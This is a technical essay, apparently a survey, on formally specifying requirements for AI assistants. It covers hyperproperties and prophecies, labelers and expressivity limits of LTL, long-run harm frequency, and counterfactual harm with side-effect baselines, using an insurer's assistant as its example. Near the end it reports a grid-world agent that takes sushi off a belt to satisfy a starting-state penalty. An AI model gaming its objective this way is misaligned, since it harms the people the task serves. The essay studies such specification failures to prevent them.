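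A prophecy gives the player the missing information. Let p₁ stand for "the first run's file will contain 'ill' at the next step" and p₂ for "the second run's reply will be A at the next step". The player always wins by picking heads if p₁ and p₂ have the same truth value and tails otherwise.

Formally, Beutner and Finkbeiner add p₁ and p₂ to the labels as new propositions that the opponent can set freely at each step, and change the requirement φ on the three runs to

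G((p₁ ↔ X ill₁) ∧ (p₂ ↔ X A₂)) → φ.

If the opponent ever sets a proposition incorrectly, the left side fails and the player wins automatically. The new propositions don't affect whether the requirement holds. No prophecy can rescue the leaky assistant, for example, since it has no run with "ill" and B. (Prophecy variables for a single trace stop the copies with wrong predictions, whereas here a wrong prediction only loses the game for the opponent.)

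Earlier work left it to the user to find suitable prophecies. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that for every finite-state system and every requirement of the form "for all runs there exist runs", there is a finite set of prophecies with which the player wins exactly if the requirement holds, and they show how to construct it. If the formula after the quantifiers is a safety property, the construction needs at most one prophecy for each pair (s, q), where s is a system state and q is a state of the automaton that tracks the formula. The prophecy for s and q is true if the opponent's future moves still allow some successful run that starts in s. The player then always moves to a state whose prophecy is true.

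For liveness requirements, the prophecies also identify the moves that lead to the next success soonest, because staying in safe states does not guarantee success. For example, if the player only has to guess the opponent's next move correctly infinitely often, a wrong guess is never fatal, so every state counts as safe and the player could guess wrong forever. LTL cannot express some prophecies, such as "b will be true at some even-numbered step", so the construction uses automata. Other prophecies have to describe several of the opponent's runs jointly, such as whether two of them will stay identical forever.

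The definition of these prophecies contains the words "some successful run", so the existential quantifier has moved into the definition of a label. Computing that label takes a full model of the system. Beutner and Finkbeiner implemented the construction in a tool called HyPro, which is limited to small systems.

Giving two copies the same coin toss and requiring equal replies would avoid the existential quantifier, but it would also reject some safe assistants. An assistant that picks its wording purely by coin toss would pass, but the assistant that tosses before opening the file would fail, even though it is safe as long as the coin stays hidden.

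### Training on several runs at once

The insurer can use model checking to find out whether a finished assistant leaks. Training requires a score, and no average over single runs can rank both constant assistants above both leaky ones, but a score for pairs of runs can. Suppose a trainer draws two independent runs and awards 1 point if the replies agree. Both constant assistants score 1. If half of all first customers are ill, both leaky assistants average 0.5. If only a tenth are ill, the leaky assistants average 0.82, because most pairs involve two healthy customers. The trainer can avoid this by deliberately giving the two copies different files, so that both leaky assistants score 0.

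Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, present a general method for training policies on HyperLTL formulas. Their main example is a grid on which a firefighter must put out three fires and a medic must reach two victims. The two must stay less than three cells apart, and the medic may not enter a burning cell. The formula says that for every path of the firefighter there is a path of the medic such that all four conditions hold. HypRL, as they call the method, handles it in three steps:

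1. It replaces "there is a path" with a function that computes the medic's path from the firefighter's, a standard technique in logic called Skolemization.
2. It replaces true and false with a number for how far the combined paths are from satisfying or violating the formula. "The agent is at its goal" becomes 1 minus its distance from the goal. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the values involved, and "or" and "eventually" take the maximum.
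3. It uses this number as the reward for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Hsu and colleagues first tested HypRL on four grid maps where two agents have to reach their goals without colliding. They compared it with an existing algorithm, CQ-learning, on its own and with a "shield" that blocks unsafe moves. The averages after 1,000 training episodes were:

| Map | Steps: CQ alone | Steps: shield | Steps: HypRL | Collisions: CQ alone | Collisions: shield | Collisions: HypRL |
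|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 | 17.4 | 7.58 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.46 | 75.2 | 11.90 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.99 | 11.50 | 12.48 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.28 | 33.46 | 23.20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

HypRL found much shorter paths on three maps. But on ISR and Pentagon it collided at least as often as plain CQ-learning (the differences are within the margin of error), even though its formula includes "never collide". The scoring may contribute to this, because a collision scores −1, the same as being two cells away from the goal, and the reward is the minimum of the parts. A collision therefore leaves the reward unchanged if an agent has not come closer than two cells to its goal.

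The other results are also mixed. On a 3 × 3 wildfire grid, HypRL needed 144 steps on average to rescue all victims, against 787 for the same learning algorithm with a hand-written reward. On a 5 × 5 grid, HypRL needed 8,058 steps, while the hand-written reward did not succeed within the limit of 10,000. But a second hand-written reward, reported in an appendix, needed only 7,058 steps on that grid and put out the fires faster, though it was no better than the first at keeping the agents close together. In a treasure-hunting task, HypRL needed 72 steps to collect treasure worth 30 after 500 training episodes, but 184 after 1,000. With the ordinary reward, the number of steps fell from 268 to 40 between those two points.

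These experiments show that a HyperLTL formula can be a useful source of rewards, but they don't show that the trained agents satisfy it. HypRL maximizes the probability that a sampled pair of paths satisfies the formula, and "for every path" covers only the paths that the trained firefighter takes. Both agents learn to cooperate, so the firefighter is unlike the opponent in the verification game. The medic's policy also depends only on the firefighter's path so far, the same restriction that makes the player lose without prophecies. This restriction matters less here because the medic can learn the firefighter's habits. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents need access to global observations and that the method assumes a fully observable environment. They derived the scoring functions from the formulas by hand.

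### Replacing knowledge with a local proposition

A similar reduction works for the knowledge operator. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, treat two states of the whole system as indistinguishable to an agent if its own local state is the same in both. They mention replacing statements about knowledge with local propositions, which depend only on the agent's local state, so that a tool for ordinary temporal logic can do the checking. Suppose the second customer's local state consists of his question and the reply. With the leaky assistant, reply A occurs only if the first customer is ill, so "the reply is A" can replace "the second customer knows that the first is ill", and the requirement that he never find out becomes G ¬A. With the assistant that always replies A, the same reply also occurs when the first customer is healthy, so the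 correct replacement is "false". Both assistants can produce the trace "ill, A", so choosing the right proposition requires examining every other state that the given assistant can reach.

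## What labels can express, and when the result is trivial

With a well-chosen proposition, a one-line formula can express a leak or a statement about what someone knows. But if a run that meets a requirement has the same label trace as a run that breaks it, every formula over the labels is wrong about one of them. If nothing limits how the labeler computes its output, a single proposition is enough for any requirement, but the result is trivial because the labeler has already computed whether the requirement holds.

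### The preimage test

Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, give an exact test for whether labels keep the right runs apart. They start from complete traces, which are infinite sequences of a robot's states, actions and observations. Ω is the set of complete traces the robot can produce, and a task T is a subset of Ω. A mapping c discards some of the information in each trace, for example by keeping only the actions and observations. The task can be posed through c only if

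c⁻¹(c(T)) = T.

Here c(T) is the set of images of the traces in T, and c⁻¹(c(T)) is the set of all traces in Ω that have one of those images, so it always includes T. If it is larger than T, some trace outside the task has the same image as a trace inside it, so a trace's image does not always determine whether the trace is in the task.

A labeler is such a mapping, from traces to label traces. Rewards, too, need labels that keep enough of the history, and *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example where the labels don't. A robot earns a reward for reaching location o after location c, but its estimated labels also include o in a cell that isn't location o. In one run, o appears twice in the labels after c, and the robot gets a reward only the second time. No reward machine over these labels can always give the correct reward, because when o first appears after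 c, the robot may be at location o or in the mislabeled cell.

### A robot in a corridor

In one of Sakçak and colleagues' examples, a robot moves left or right in a corridor of ten cells. It may start in any cell and has no sensor. Its task is to visit cell 1, at the left end.

The formula F x₁ expresses the task over states, but the task fails the test over actions. Suppose one robot starts in cell 1, another starts in cell 2, and both move right forever. Their action sequences are identical, but only the first robot has visited cell 1, so c⁻¹(c(T)) contains the second robot's trace, which is not in T. Some action sequences do determine whether the robot visits cell 1, since nine moves to the left reach it from any cell, but the test requires all of them to do so.

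Some tasks can also be stated over observations but not over states. Suppose the robot has a sensor that measures the distance to the left wall but gets the sign wrong at random, so that it reads 4 or −4 in cell 4. The same path can then produce either sign, so the sequence of states doesn't determine whether the robot has completed the task "get at least one negative reading".

Sakçak and colleagues also consider belief sets. A belief set contains every state that is compatible with the possible starting states and the actions and observations so far. A formula over belief sets can look the same as one over states, but x₁ then means "the robot may be in cell 1, as far as it can tell". Their table lists which combinations can occur when we try to express one task in LTL in all three ways:

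| Over states | Over actions and observations | Over belief sets | Can this occur? | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | no | actions and observations determine belief sets |
| no | yes | no | yes | get a negative reading |
| no | yes | yes | yes | get a clear "light" or "dark" reading in a half-lit area |
| yes | no | no | yes | visit cell 1 without a sensor |
| yes | no | yes | no | actions and observations determine belief sets |
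| yes | yes | no | no | a lemma with a sketched proof |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | keep returning to a goal, with a goal detector |

The lemma behind "yes, yes, no" appears to be false. The apparent counterexample is a robot with two cells, the actions "stay" and "swap", no sensor and an unknown start. The task "always stay" can be written as G stay over actions or as G x₁ ∨ G x₂ over states. Belief sets cannot express it, because the belief set is {1, 2} at every step whatever the robot does. The sketched proof combines the states of one trace with the actions of another and assumes that the robot can produce the combined trace, which fails here because a robot that swaps cells doesn't stay where it is.

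A task can also pass the preimage test without being expressible as an LTL formula. Suppose the robot's state includes a hidden clock that alternates between "tick" and "tock", starting with "tick", and the sensor reports a bit that changes freely. The task requires the bit to be 1 at every tick. A short LTL formula over states or belief sets can express this, since both include the clock. The task passes the preimage test for observations because the bits alone determine whether a run complies. But no LTL formula over the bits expresses it, because LTL cannot pick out every second step. The pattern "yes, no, yes" for states, observations and belief sets can therefore occur for LTL formulas as well. Adding a proposition "tick" to the labels would solve the problem, and enrichment works best for gaps of this kind.

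### A proposition for the requirement itself

Adding propositions can make a requirement pass the preimage test but never makes a passing requirement fail, because runs with different labels still have different labels afterward. In the extreme case, we can add a proposition p that is true exactly when the requirement holds, and the formula is then G p for any requirement.

The construction is trivial, but the labeler has to output a value for p at every step from the information it has. Suppose first that every run ends and that the trace marks its last step. Let P be any set of finite traces. The labeler sets p to true at every step before the last, and at the last step it sets p to true if and only if the whole run is in P. Then G p holds for exactly the runs in P.

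On finite runs, a trace labeler can therefore capture every trace property. An insurer could require that the number of refusals in a day be prime, which no LTL formula over the proposition "refused" can express. P may even be undecidable, since nothing so far requires the labeler to be a program.

If the trace doesn't mark its last step, the labeler can set p to true whenever the trace so far is in P. The right formula is then GF p, because on a finite run "always eventually p" means that p is true at the last step. G p would be too strict, since it would require every initial segment of the run to be in P.

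### Trace labels on infinite runs

An infinite run has no last step at which a label could record whether the whole run meets the requirement. On such a run, GF p means that p is true infinitely often, where p may be any condition on the trace so far. With finitely many such labels, LTL can express exactly the finite Boolean combinations (using "and", "or" and "not") of requirements of the form GF p. Allowing only finitely many labels doesn't reduce what LTL can express, because each formula is finite and so uses only finitely many labels.

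Every such combination is already an LTL formula. To show that there are no others, take any LTL formula φ over trace labels:

1. Translate φ into a deterministic Muller automaton. This is a finite-state machine that reads the label sets and accepts or rejects an infinite run according to which of its states it enters infinitely often.
2. The trace so far determines the labels so far, and these determine the automaton's current state. "The automaton is in state q" is therefore also a trace label, which we can call at_q. (It is a history variable.)
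3. φ holds if the states that the automaton enters infinitely often form one of its accepting sets. For an accepting set F, this means GF at_q for every q in F and ¬GF at_q for every other state. Joining these conditions with "or", over all the accepting sets, gives a formula equivalent to φ.

For example, requirement (a), that every complaint is answered before the case closes, becomes

¬GF failed ∧ GF ¬open.

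The label "open" is true while a complaint is unanswered. The label "failed" becomes true if the case closes while "open" is true, and then stays true.

Logicians have known a version of this result since the 1980s. Esparza, Rubio and Sickert (2023), in *A Simple Rewrite System for the Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic*, recount a theorem by Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck about LTL with added past operators. Every formula of that logic is equivalent to a conjunction of formulas GFφ ∨ FGψ, where φ and ψ contain only past operators. A formula with only past operators depends only on the trace so far, so it is a trace label, and FGψ is the same as ¬GF¬ψ. According to *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023), Manna and Pnueli used this normal form for what they called reactivity properties in their safety-progress hierarchy. In the worst case, the early translation procedures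 increased formula size beyond any fixed tower of exponentials, and a procedure from 2020 reduced this growth to a single exponential.

We can also check the result against the Borel hierarchy, which classifies sets of infinite sequences by how they are built from simple ones. A set is open if each run in it has a finite initial segment that guarantees membership. Safety properties are the complements of open sets. The next level consists of the countable intersections of open sets, called Π⁰₂ sets, and their complements, called Σ⁰₂ sets.

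GF p belongs to Π⁰₂, since it is the intersection, over all n, of the open sets "p is true at some step after n". Conversely, every Π⁰₂ set has the form GF p. Such a set is the intersection of open sets O₁, O₂, O₃ and so on. A history variable moves one place along this list whenever the trace so far guarantees membership in the next set. If p is true exactly at the steps where the variable advances, then p is true infinitely often if and only if the run is in every set on the list.

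Trace labels and LTL together therefore capture the Boolean combinations of Π⁰₂ sets. The literature on automata agrees:

- *An Effective Property of ω-Rational Functions* (2018) places every ω-regular set in this class. These are the sets of infinite sequences that finite automata recognize.
- *Borel Ranks and Wadge Degrees of Context Free Omega Languages* (2007) notes that deterministic Muller automata stay within the class whatever kind of storage they have.
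- Casares and Ohlmann (2025), in *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ_2^0) objectives*, equate the class with what deterministic parity automata recognize if they may have infinitely many states. *Positional ω-regular languages* (2024) makes the same identification.

A parity automaton with infinitely many states assigns one of finitely many priorities to each step and accepts or rejects according to the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often. Its states correspond to a trace labeler's unlimited memory, and its priorities correspond to the labeler's finitely many labels.

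### The long-run frequency of harm

Suppose "harm" is a reliable trace label. The insurer tolerates occasional harm but requires its frequency, the share of harmful steps among the first n steps, to tend to zero as n grows. Then FG(frequency < 1/m) must hold for every m. This is an infinite conjunction, and no finite formula over trace labels can replace it.

To see why, suppose that harm can occur or not at any step and that some Boolean combination of GF p₁, …, GF p_k expresses the requirement. We build a run in stages. In stage m, the frequency of harm must stay at or below 1/m. Call a label dead if it can never be true again as long as the run respects the current cap. Each stage has three parts:

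1. If the run can reach a point at which some label is dead, it goes there. We repeat this until no more labels can die.
2. The run makes every surviving label true at least once more, which is possible because none of them can die under this cap.
3. The run continues without harm until the frequency is low enough for the next cap.

Dead labels stay dead because later caps are stricter. Since there are only k labels, no more become dead after some stage M. From then on, the other labels are true again and again, and the dead ones are never true. The frequency tends to zero, so this run meets the requirement.

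A second run follows the first until the point in stage M after the last label has died, then keeps the cap at 1/M forever. It can still make every surviving label true infinitely often, and in between it can let the frequency climb close to 1/M again and again, which breaks the requirement. But the same labels are true infinitely often in both runs, so the Boolean combination has the same value for both, which is a contradiction.

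The Borel hierarchy leads to the same conclusion. *Aspects of Classical Descriptive Set Theory* (2013) reports Ki and Linton's theorem that, for any nonempty Π⁰₂ set X, the sequences whose long-run frequency lies in X form a Π⁰₃-complete set. This applies to X = {0}, so the set of sequences with long-run frequency 0 is Π⁰₃-complete and therefore not Σ⁰₃. Every Boolean combination of Π⁰₂ sets is Σ⁰₃, so this set is not such a combination.

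Similar requirements can be much easier to express:

| Requirement | Written out | Are trace labels enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The frequency tends to zero | for every m, FG(frequency < 1/m) | no |
| The frequency keeps returning close to zero | for every m, GF(frequency < 1/m) | yes |
| The frequency eventually stays below 1% by some fixed margin | for some m, FG(frequency ≤ 0.01 − 1/m) | yes |
| There are never more than √n harms in the first n steps | G(harms ≤ √n) | yes |

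*The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) classifies conditions on long-run averages in this way. If a harmful step counts as −1 and any other step as 0, "the average keeps returning close to zero" is one of the paper's Π⁰₂ conditions. Casares and Ohlmann describe mean-payoff objectives as typical of the class that trace labels can capture, which is right for the second-level variants but not for "tends to zero". The √n rule is probably the best replacement for the insurer, because it is a safety property and implies that the frequency tends to zero.

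Another solution is to extend the logic instead of the labels. *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Series of Events* (2026) describes an existing logic that attaches rewards to subformulas and bounds their long-run average, so it can express the frequency requirement directly. Such extensions can make computation harder. In a related logic whose formulas have averages as values, even approximating those values is undecidable.

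The gap also disappears in a finite environment when the agent chooses its actions from the current state alone. With probability one, such an agent ends up in a group of states that it never leaves, and each transition possible within that group recurs with positive frequency. Harm therefore has a long-run frequency of zero exactly when FG ¬harm holds, except on a set of runs with probability zero. The difference matters for agents with unlimited memory and for environments that keep changing.

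### Labels that depend on the system

Given a complete description of the assistant and its environment, a system-dependent labeler can capture any requirement, including the insurer's requirements (b), (c) and (d). It checks the requirement once and sets p to the result at every step of every run. For the requirement about private data, it sets p to true for the two assistants that always give the same reply and to false for the two leaky ones. G p then classifies all four correctly.

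But the original trace no longer determines whether G p is true. The trace "ill, A" satisfies the formula if it comes from the assistant that always replies A, and violates it if it comes from the leaky one. We therefore have to apply the preimage test to pairs of a system and a trace, and a labeler that ignores the system fails that test.

An auditor who has only the log can no longer work out the labels. If the insurer retrains the assistant, a stored conversation may need a new label even though its text hasn't changed. The new labels also affect training. With trace labels, the two constant assistants and the two leaky ones had the same total score, but with the new labels the totals are 2 and 0. The objective now depends on the whole policy, while standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume a reward function that stays the same as the policy changes.

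A labeler that uses only a model of the environment, as in the two-office example, avoids this last problem. That model is fixed within each office, so the labels there depend only on the trace, and retraining the assistant doesn't change the label of an old conversation.

### Comparing formalisms under fixed labels

The freedom to choose labels undermines many claims that one formalism is more expressive than another. Subramani and colleagues avoid the problem by holding the labels fixed. In their comparison, the atomic propositions of LTL are transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Reward machines take the same transitions as input, as do Markov rewards, which assign a number to each transition and sum the numbers with a discount factor γ.

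With these labels, reward machines can express every ordering of policies that Markov rewards can, and some that Markov rewards cannot. LTL is not comparable with either. If the labeler may use the history, reward machines lose this advantage. In the coffee example, a Markov reward can't depend on whether the robot already had the coffee when it reached the office, unless the state records this. But if we add a trace label "delivered", which is true when the robot arrives with coffee, a Markov reward of 1 for "delivered" replaces the reward machine.

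Toro Icarte and colleagues show that what a reward machine can express depends on what it reads. A machine with one state can express any Markov reward. A machine can also express a history-dependent reward if the reward depends only on which of finitely many regular expressions over transitions the history matches. If a trace labeler may instead output the label "reward 5 now", a machine with one state can express any history-dependent reward that takes finitely many values.

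Richer labels don't remove every difference between LTL and reward machines. An LTL formula is either true or false for each run. If the environment and the policies are deterministic, each policy has one run and scores 0 or 1, so LTL cannot strictly rank three such policies, whatever the labels, while reward machines can.

LTL also has a lasting advantage. Suppose an agent moves to its goal with probability ε at each step and otherwise waits. The probability of F goal is 1 for every positive ε and 0 for ε = 0. A discounted reward cannot reproduce this ordering because its expected value changes continuously with the policy, so if it is the same for every positive ε, it has the same value at ε = 0. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, an agent with ε = 0.001 scores about 0.09, and the score approaches 0 as ε does. Trace labels do not change this as long as the rewards are bounded,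 but a system-dependent label such as "this policy will reach the goal with probability one" would allow a discounted reward to reproduce the ordering.

The set of policies also affects the ranking. Subramani and colleagues consider only policies that choose an action from the current state. For these, orderings based on a policy's discounted transition frequencies are near the top of their hierarchy and reward machines are near the bottom. If policies may use the history, a reward machine can give different rewards to two policies with the same transition frequencies, so the frequency-based orderings can no longer express everything that reward machines can. Adding a history variable to the agent's state has a similar effect, since it also enlarges the set of policies.

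Subramani and colleagues use a construction similar to the trivial one in one of their positive results. They consider a formalism that adds up discounted Markov rewards and applies an arbitrary function f to the total. It is as expressive as an arbitrary function from runs to numbers, because the total can encode the entire run. For example, if there are eight transitions with rewards 1 to 8 and γ is 1/10, the digits of the total list every transition in order, and f can assign any value to that run. They acknowledge that a computer with finite precision can't do this, and suggest repeating the comparison with limited precision, with restrictions on f such as continuity or computability, and with a cap on the number of reward functions.

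### Restrictions on the labeler

Similar restrictions on the labeler make it meaningful to say that labels can or cannot express a requirement.

With a fixed vocabulary, the engineer chooses the basic propositions before anyone states the requirement. Sakçak and colleagues do this with states, actions and observations, so their test sometimes returns "no". The restriction achieves little if the vocabulary already includes "deceived", so each proposition needs a meaning that someone can check without referring to the requirement.

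If the labeler is a finite-state machine that reads a fixed vocabulary, LTL over its labels can express exactly the ω-regular requirements. It can express all of them because the labeler can run a Muller automaton for the requirement and output its state, and nothing more because the labeler and an automaton for the formula together form a finite automaton. Landweber showed that an algorithm can decide whether an ω-regular requirement is in Π⁰₂, which holds exactly when a single formula GF p with a finite-memory label p can express the requirement.

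This restriction excludes most requirements about averages. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) proves that no finite automaton can recognize the set of sequences that have a long-run average. An ω-regular set is a finite union of simpler sets. Each run in one of these simpler sets is a finite opening followed by an endless series of blocks from a fixed collection. If every run in one of them has a long-run average, they must all have the same one, since otherwise we could alternate ever longer stretches of blocks with different averages and the average would not converge. The automaton could therefore accept runs with only finitely many averages, but infinitely many are possible.

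If the labeler has no access to the policy, the formula's truth depends only on the trace in a given environment, so an auditor with the log and a fixed model of that environment can check it. This restriction is a serious drawback for the insurer, because it rules out correct labels for private data and for deception that depends on intent. A compromise is to state what access the labeler has, such as one extra run with a different customer file.

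**Bounded computation.** Requiring the labeler to be a program rules out almost everything the trivial construction can capture on finite runs, because there are only countably many programs but uncountably many sets of finite traces. Sakçak and colleagues similarly define a specification as a finite description of a set whose membership is easy to compute. A time limit is stricter, since a labeler that has to respond between two messages can't search all the assistant's possible behaviors. But no reasonable limit excludes the trivial construction when the requirement is simple. For example, checking that no case closes with an unanswered complaint takes one bit of memory, and a label that reports a violation is hardly more complicated than the formula it replaces.

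## Harm labels computed from simulated alternatives

To check requirement (b), that no customer ends up worse off than if the assistant had done nothing, a labeler has to simulate the alternative and compare the two outcomes. (Some formal tests for intention also rely on simulated alternatives.)

### The rollout procedure

The usual tool is a structural causal model, in which a fixed function computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms stand for everything the model leaves to chance, so once they have values, nothing else is random. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use such models to estimate what would have happened to individual patients under a different treatment policy. A labeler for "harmed" can follow the same method:

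1. Take the observed step, consisting of the situation x, the action a and the outcome y.
2. Infer how probable each value of the noise is, given x, a and y.
3. Replace a with a baseline action ā and keep the noise.
4. Roll the model forward to find the alternative outcome y*.
5. Subtract the utility of y from the utility of y*, and count a negative result as zero.
6. Average this loss over the possible noise values and output "harmed" if the average exceeds a threshold.

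Suppose the clerk on duty is equally likely to be strict or generous. Without the assistant, the strict clerk would pay €600 and the generous one €1,000. The log doesn't include the clerk's name, but it records that the €800 was approved within a minute, which the generous clerk does in three cases out of four and the strict clerk in one out of four. The generous clerk was therefore on duty with probability 0.75. The loss is €200 if the clerk was generous and €0 if the clerk was strict, so the average loss is 0.75 × €200 + 0.25 × €0 = €150. With a threshold of €100, the label is "harmed".

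Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action, given its outcome, as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over all alternative outcomes y*, Y_ā is the outcome under the baseline action and U is the utility of the person affected. For continuous outcomes an integral replaces the sum. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Averaged over outcomes, benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between a and ā. An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent to extra harm if the benefit grows by the same amount. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm.

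### Equal recovery rates with different harm

The main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but no patient who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it. In the model, the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated, so half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have survived without it. The expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

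A yes-or-no label loses some of this information. The value of h is 0.5 for each death after treatment 2. A threshold of 0.4 marks all these deaths as harm and a threshold of 0.6 marks none, so either threshold mislabels half of them.

Richens and colleagues also study objectives that score only the situation, the action and the outcome. They prove that, under mild conditions, for every such objective there is some change in the environment after which an agent that maximizes it may choose a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility and less harm. They prove this by constructing environments in which every action has the same outcome frequencies but a different amount of harm. The result is the counterpart for rewards of the limit on trace labelers. It doesn't show how often such changes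 occur in practice.

### The drug-dose study

Richens and colleagues tried their formula on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took a dose-response model from a meta-analysis of randomized trials:

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε.

Here y is the improvement in symptoms, a is the daily dose in milligrams and f is a smooth curve. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary randomly around their averages, ε is residual noise, and the baseline is a dose of zero.

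The dose with the largest average improvement is 19.3 mg. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues also report that a lower dose can reduce harm by 90% while reducing the improvement by only 2%. With the parameters they list, the 90% reduction occurs at about 16.3 mg, while the 17.3 mg dose cuts harm by about 77% and the improvement by just under 1%.

In absolute terms, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is 10.4 points on the symptom scale. The expected harm is only about 0.005 points, because under the model roughly 0.4% of patients do worse than they would without the drug. The study shows that the calculation is feasible and can change a decision, but the change prevents very little harm.

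The result also assumes that each patient's residual noise, ε, is the same at both doses, so it cancels. If part of the noise were chance variation that would have differed at dose zero, the harm would be larger. A trial that observes each patient at only one dose can't show whether the assumption holds.

### Between 0 and 40% harmed

A model that correctly predicts the result of every intervention can still leave harm undetermined. Suppose that 50% of patients recover untreated and 60% recover with treatment, and that a large randomized trial has established both figures beyond doubt. All three columns of the following table are consistent with the trial:

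| Patients who recover | Least harm | Independent outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| with or without treatment | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| only with treatment | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| only without treatment (harmed) | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| in neither case | 40% | 20% | 0% |

In general, the share harmed is at least P(recovers untreated) − P(recovers treated), or zero if this is negative. It is at most the smaller of P(recovers untreated) and P(dies treated), which are 50% and 40% here. We cannot tell from the trial whether a particular patient who died after treatment would have lived untreated. In the "least harm" column none of these patients would have, and in the "most harm" column all of them would have.

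*What's the Harm?* (2022) makes the same point about tests that compare two versions of a website. If half the users shown each version click, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to start clicking and the other half to stop.

Data about individuals can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In the first, 90% recover without treatment and 100% with it. In the second, 10% recover without treatment and 20% with it. The overall rates are still 50% and 60%, but the treatment can't have harmed anyone in the first group, where everyone recovers with treatment. It harms at most 10% of the second group, and so at most 5% of all patients. A different division into equal groups could reveal harm. If treatment lowers recovery from 80% to 60% in one group and raises it from 20% to 60% in the other, it harms at least 10% of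 all patients. *What's the Harm?* derives the tightest possible bounds from such data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of the causal structure to tighten such bounds.

Another option is to assume monotonicity, meaning that an action that helps on average never makes an individual worse off. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) lists it among the assumptions that can reduce the bounds to a single number. This assumption is useless for a harm label because it sets the harm of every such action to zero in advance. Oberst and Sontag's Gumbel-max model has the same effect when there are only two possible outcomes, because it then implies monotonicity. A labeler built on this model would mark the treatment in the table as having harmed nobody.

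A cautious labeler can use the upper bound instead. Richens and colleagues point out that this guarantees the chosen degree of harm aversion. But in this example the labeler would attribute every death after treatment to the treatment, including deaths that nothing could have prevented.

### Shared random seeds

Simulators usually draw their chance events from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. Running the actual action and the baseline with the same seed is meant to make luck the same in both, and it prevents false reports of harm when the two actions are identical. Suppose the assistant takes exactly the baseline action and staff pay €600 or €1,000 with equal probability. With separate seeds, the simulated alternative comes out €400 higher in a quarter of cases, and the labeler reports harm. With a shared seed, the difference is always zero.

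But the seed doesn't determine which outcome goes with which random number. Oberst and Sontag show this with a numerical example, here adapted to the insurer. A claim can end in four ways:

| Payment | Probability with the assistant | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| €400 | 25% | 0% |
| €800 | 25% | 25% |
| €600 | 30% | 25% |
| €1,000 | 20% | 50% |

The simulator draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes down the table, adding up probabilities until the total exceeds the number. If the customer received €800, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Without the assistant, the same number gives €600, so the assistant did no harm. If the programmer had listed €1,000 before €600, the customer would still receive €800 for numbers in that range, but the alternative would be €1,000 and the label would be "harmed". No amount of payment data can show which order is right, because both orders give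 the same probabilities.

The Gumbel-max model avoids this dependence on the order by drawing a separate random number for each outcome. It also rules out counterintuitive answers such as the €600, since removing the assistant makes €600 less likely and leaves the probability of €800 unchanged. But Oberst and Sontag stress that data can't test such assumptions.

Sharing a seed can also go wrong if the assistant's action triggers one more chance event than the baseline, because every later event in that rollout then uses a different random number from its counterpart. Giving each event its own random number, identified by type and time, prevents this. When an agent trains in a simulator, the simulator is its actual environment and the recorded random numbers are the real noise. Shared seeds therefore give the correct alternative for that simulator, whereas no record of the noise exists for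 the insurer's office.

### Four baselines for requirement (b)

The labeler also needs a precise meaning for "if the assistant had done nothing". Consider a customer in the office where the staff would have paid €1,000. On Monday the assistant tells her it will handle her claim, so she doesn't contact the staff. On Friday, the last day for settling, it advises her to accept €800, and she does. If it had stayed silent on Friday, the claim would have lapsed. The insurer's guidelines recommend an offer of €700.

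| Baseline | Alternative to the €800 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | €0, which she had before the assistant acted | none |
| Inaction throughout | €1,000 from the staff | €200 |
| Inaction at this step | €0, because the claim lapses on Friday | none |
| Default policy at this step | €700 under the guidelines | none |

Only inaction throughout gives the verdict that (b) requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared the first three baselines in small grid worlds. Their agents earned a reward for a task and paid a penalty for moving the environment away from the baseline state. One measure of this deviation is relative reachability,

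d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max{R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0},

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and R(s; z) measures how easily the agent can reach state z from s. The sum runs over all states z in S. Turner and co-authors' attainable utility measure replaces the states z with a set of reward functions and averages how much the agent's ability to earn each reward has changed. Neither measure requires a utility function for the people affected. But both measure the agent's options, so neither can replace the customer's utility in (b).

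**Starting state.** In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the starting state can't be reached again, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. With either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty, the agent did so and scored 0 out of a best possible 1, compared with 0.8 with no penalty. If the insurer used this baseline, the assistant would be blamed for a storm that damages a customer's roof during the conversation.

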